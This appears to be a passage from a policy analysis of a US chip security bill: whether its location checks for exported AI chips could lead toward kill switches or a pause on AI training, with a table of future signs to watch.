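Opponents can still point out that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, is the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which recommended chips that disable themselves when a licence expires. Petrie, who designed the off-switch, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He told Transformer that Nvidia's processors already contain the key that location checks need. These connections make it harder to persuade chip companies that the law would go no further than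 location checks, even though people can honestly support a modest law while hoping for a stronger one later.

Other backers have less obvious interest in a pause. FDD Action (2026) praised the study of enhancements and the clause protecting the chips' functions. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) wants location checks to become standard because the United States does not know where its chips go. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for exploring location checks to keep chips out of countries of concern. The original bill in the U.S. Congress record cited the prospect of "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries.

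As long as chipmakers sell everything they can produce, easier exports mostly change where the chips go, so larger shipments would not necessarily make a pause harder. But the US government would find it harder to turn off exported chips without a licence check than chips in Virginia or Texas.

### Why it could stop at location

Successive drafts have moved away from anything like a pause. The May 2025 bill allowed its study to recommend mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), drafted that August, kept this purpose but added the clause about kill switches. The June 2026 text dropped the purpose and instead directed Commerce to consider American technological leadership and industry feedback. It offers little support to a Secretary worried about an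 AI catastrophe, who could have relied on the earlier wording.

Software may also satisfy the law so cheaply that nobody pays for new hardware. Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the company would not tell Reuters whether the software could prevent smuggling. If Commerce accepts such software and it seems to work, Nvidia will have no commercial reason to add security blocks. If smugglers defeat it, Congress may ask for something stronger, so location checks could do more for licence enforcement by failing than by succeeding.

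Location checks that the United States built to keep chips from China may also make a later agreement with China harder. Transformer reports that the Act appears to have added to Chinese officials' worries about Nvidia's chips. Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as one problem because either could make foreign customers trust it less. However, Ansari includes location tracking among the mechanisms that a US-China agreement would need. China might accept the same technology if both countries ran the servers and American chips also had to respond to them. Negotiating that arrangement would be harder if BIS had already run the system alone for years.

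Finally, fear of mandatory kill switches could defeat a bill that requires location checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that the study in the 2025 bill could easily lead to such switches, and cited the RAND and CNAS proposals as evidence. Lawmakers have since removed the part of the study it objected to, which weakens the argument. But supporters won votes partly by promising that there would be no kill switch. If they asked for one in 2029, opponents would quote that promise, and companies would trust the next modest bill less.

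### Signs to watch for

Steps that an anti-smuggling law does not need would be stronger evidence that the United States was moving towards a pause. Better location checks, stronger protection against tampering and a larger register would not show this, because they would all help catch smugglers. The dates in the table assume that the president signs the June text on 20 December 2026.

| When | Sign of a first step | Sign of a final one |
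|---|---|---|
| July 2027, Commerce's first report | It proposes research on metering or expiring licences | It proposes only better location software |
| December 2027, final rule | Chips must be able to accept new checks later | Company attestations cover most exported chips |
| End of 2028, first study of enhancements | Commerce pays for test chips with a built-in licence check | Commerce finds that no enhancement is needed |
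| Any time | A bill covers chips inside the United States | A law forbids any mechanism that can stop a chip |
| Any time | Another government helps run the servers or gets a key | Only Nvidia and US officials run the system |

The July 2027 report will be the earliest of the dated signs, but it will be weak evidence, since listing a research topic commits nobody to building anything. A test chip with a circuit that can stop it would be much stronger evidence, because somebody would have to pay for it and location checks don't need such a circuit. Even if the test succeeded, the circuit might be used only in exported chips. The clearest legal sign would be a bill that covered American data centres, where smuggling is not the problem and which hold most of the AI chips a pause would have to stop.
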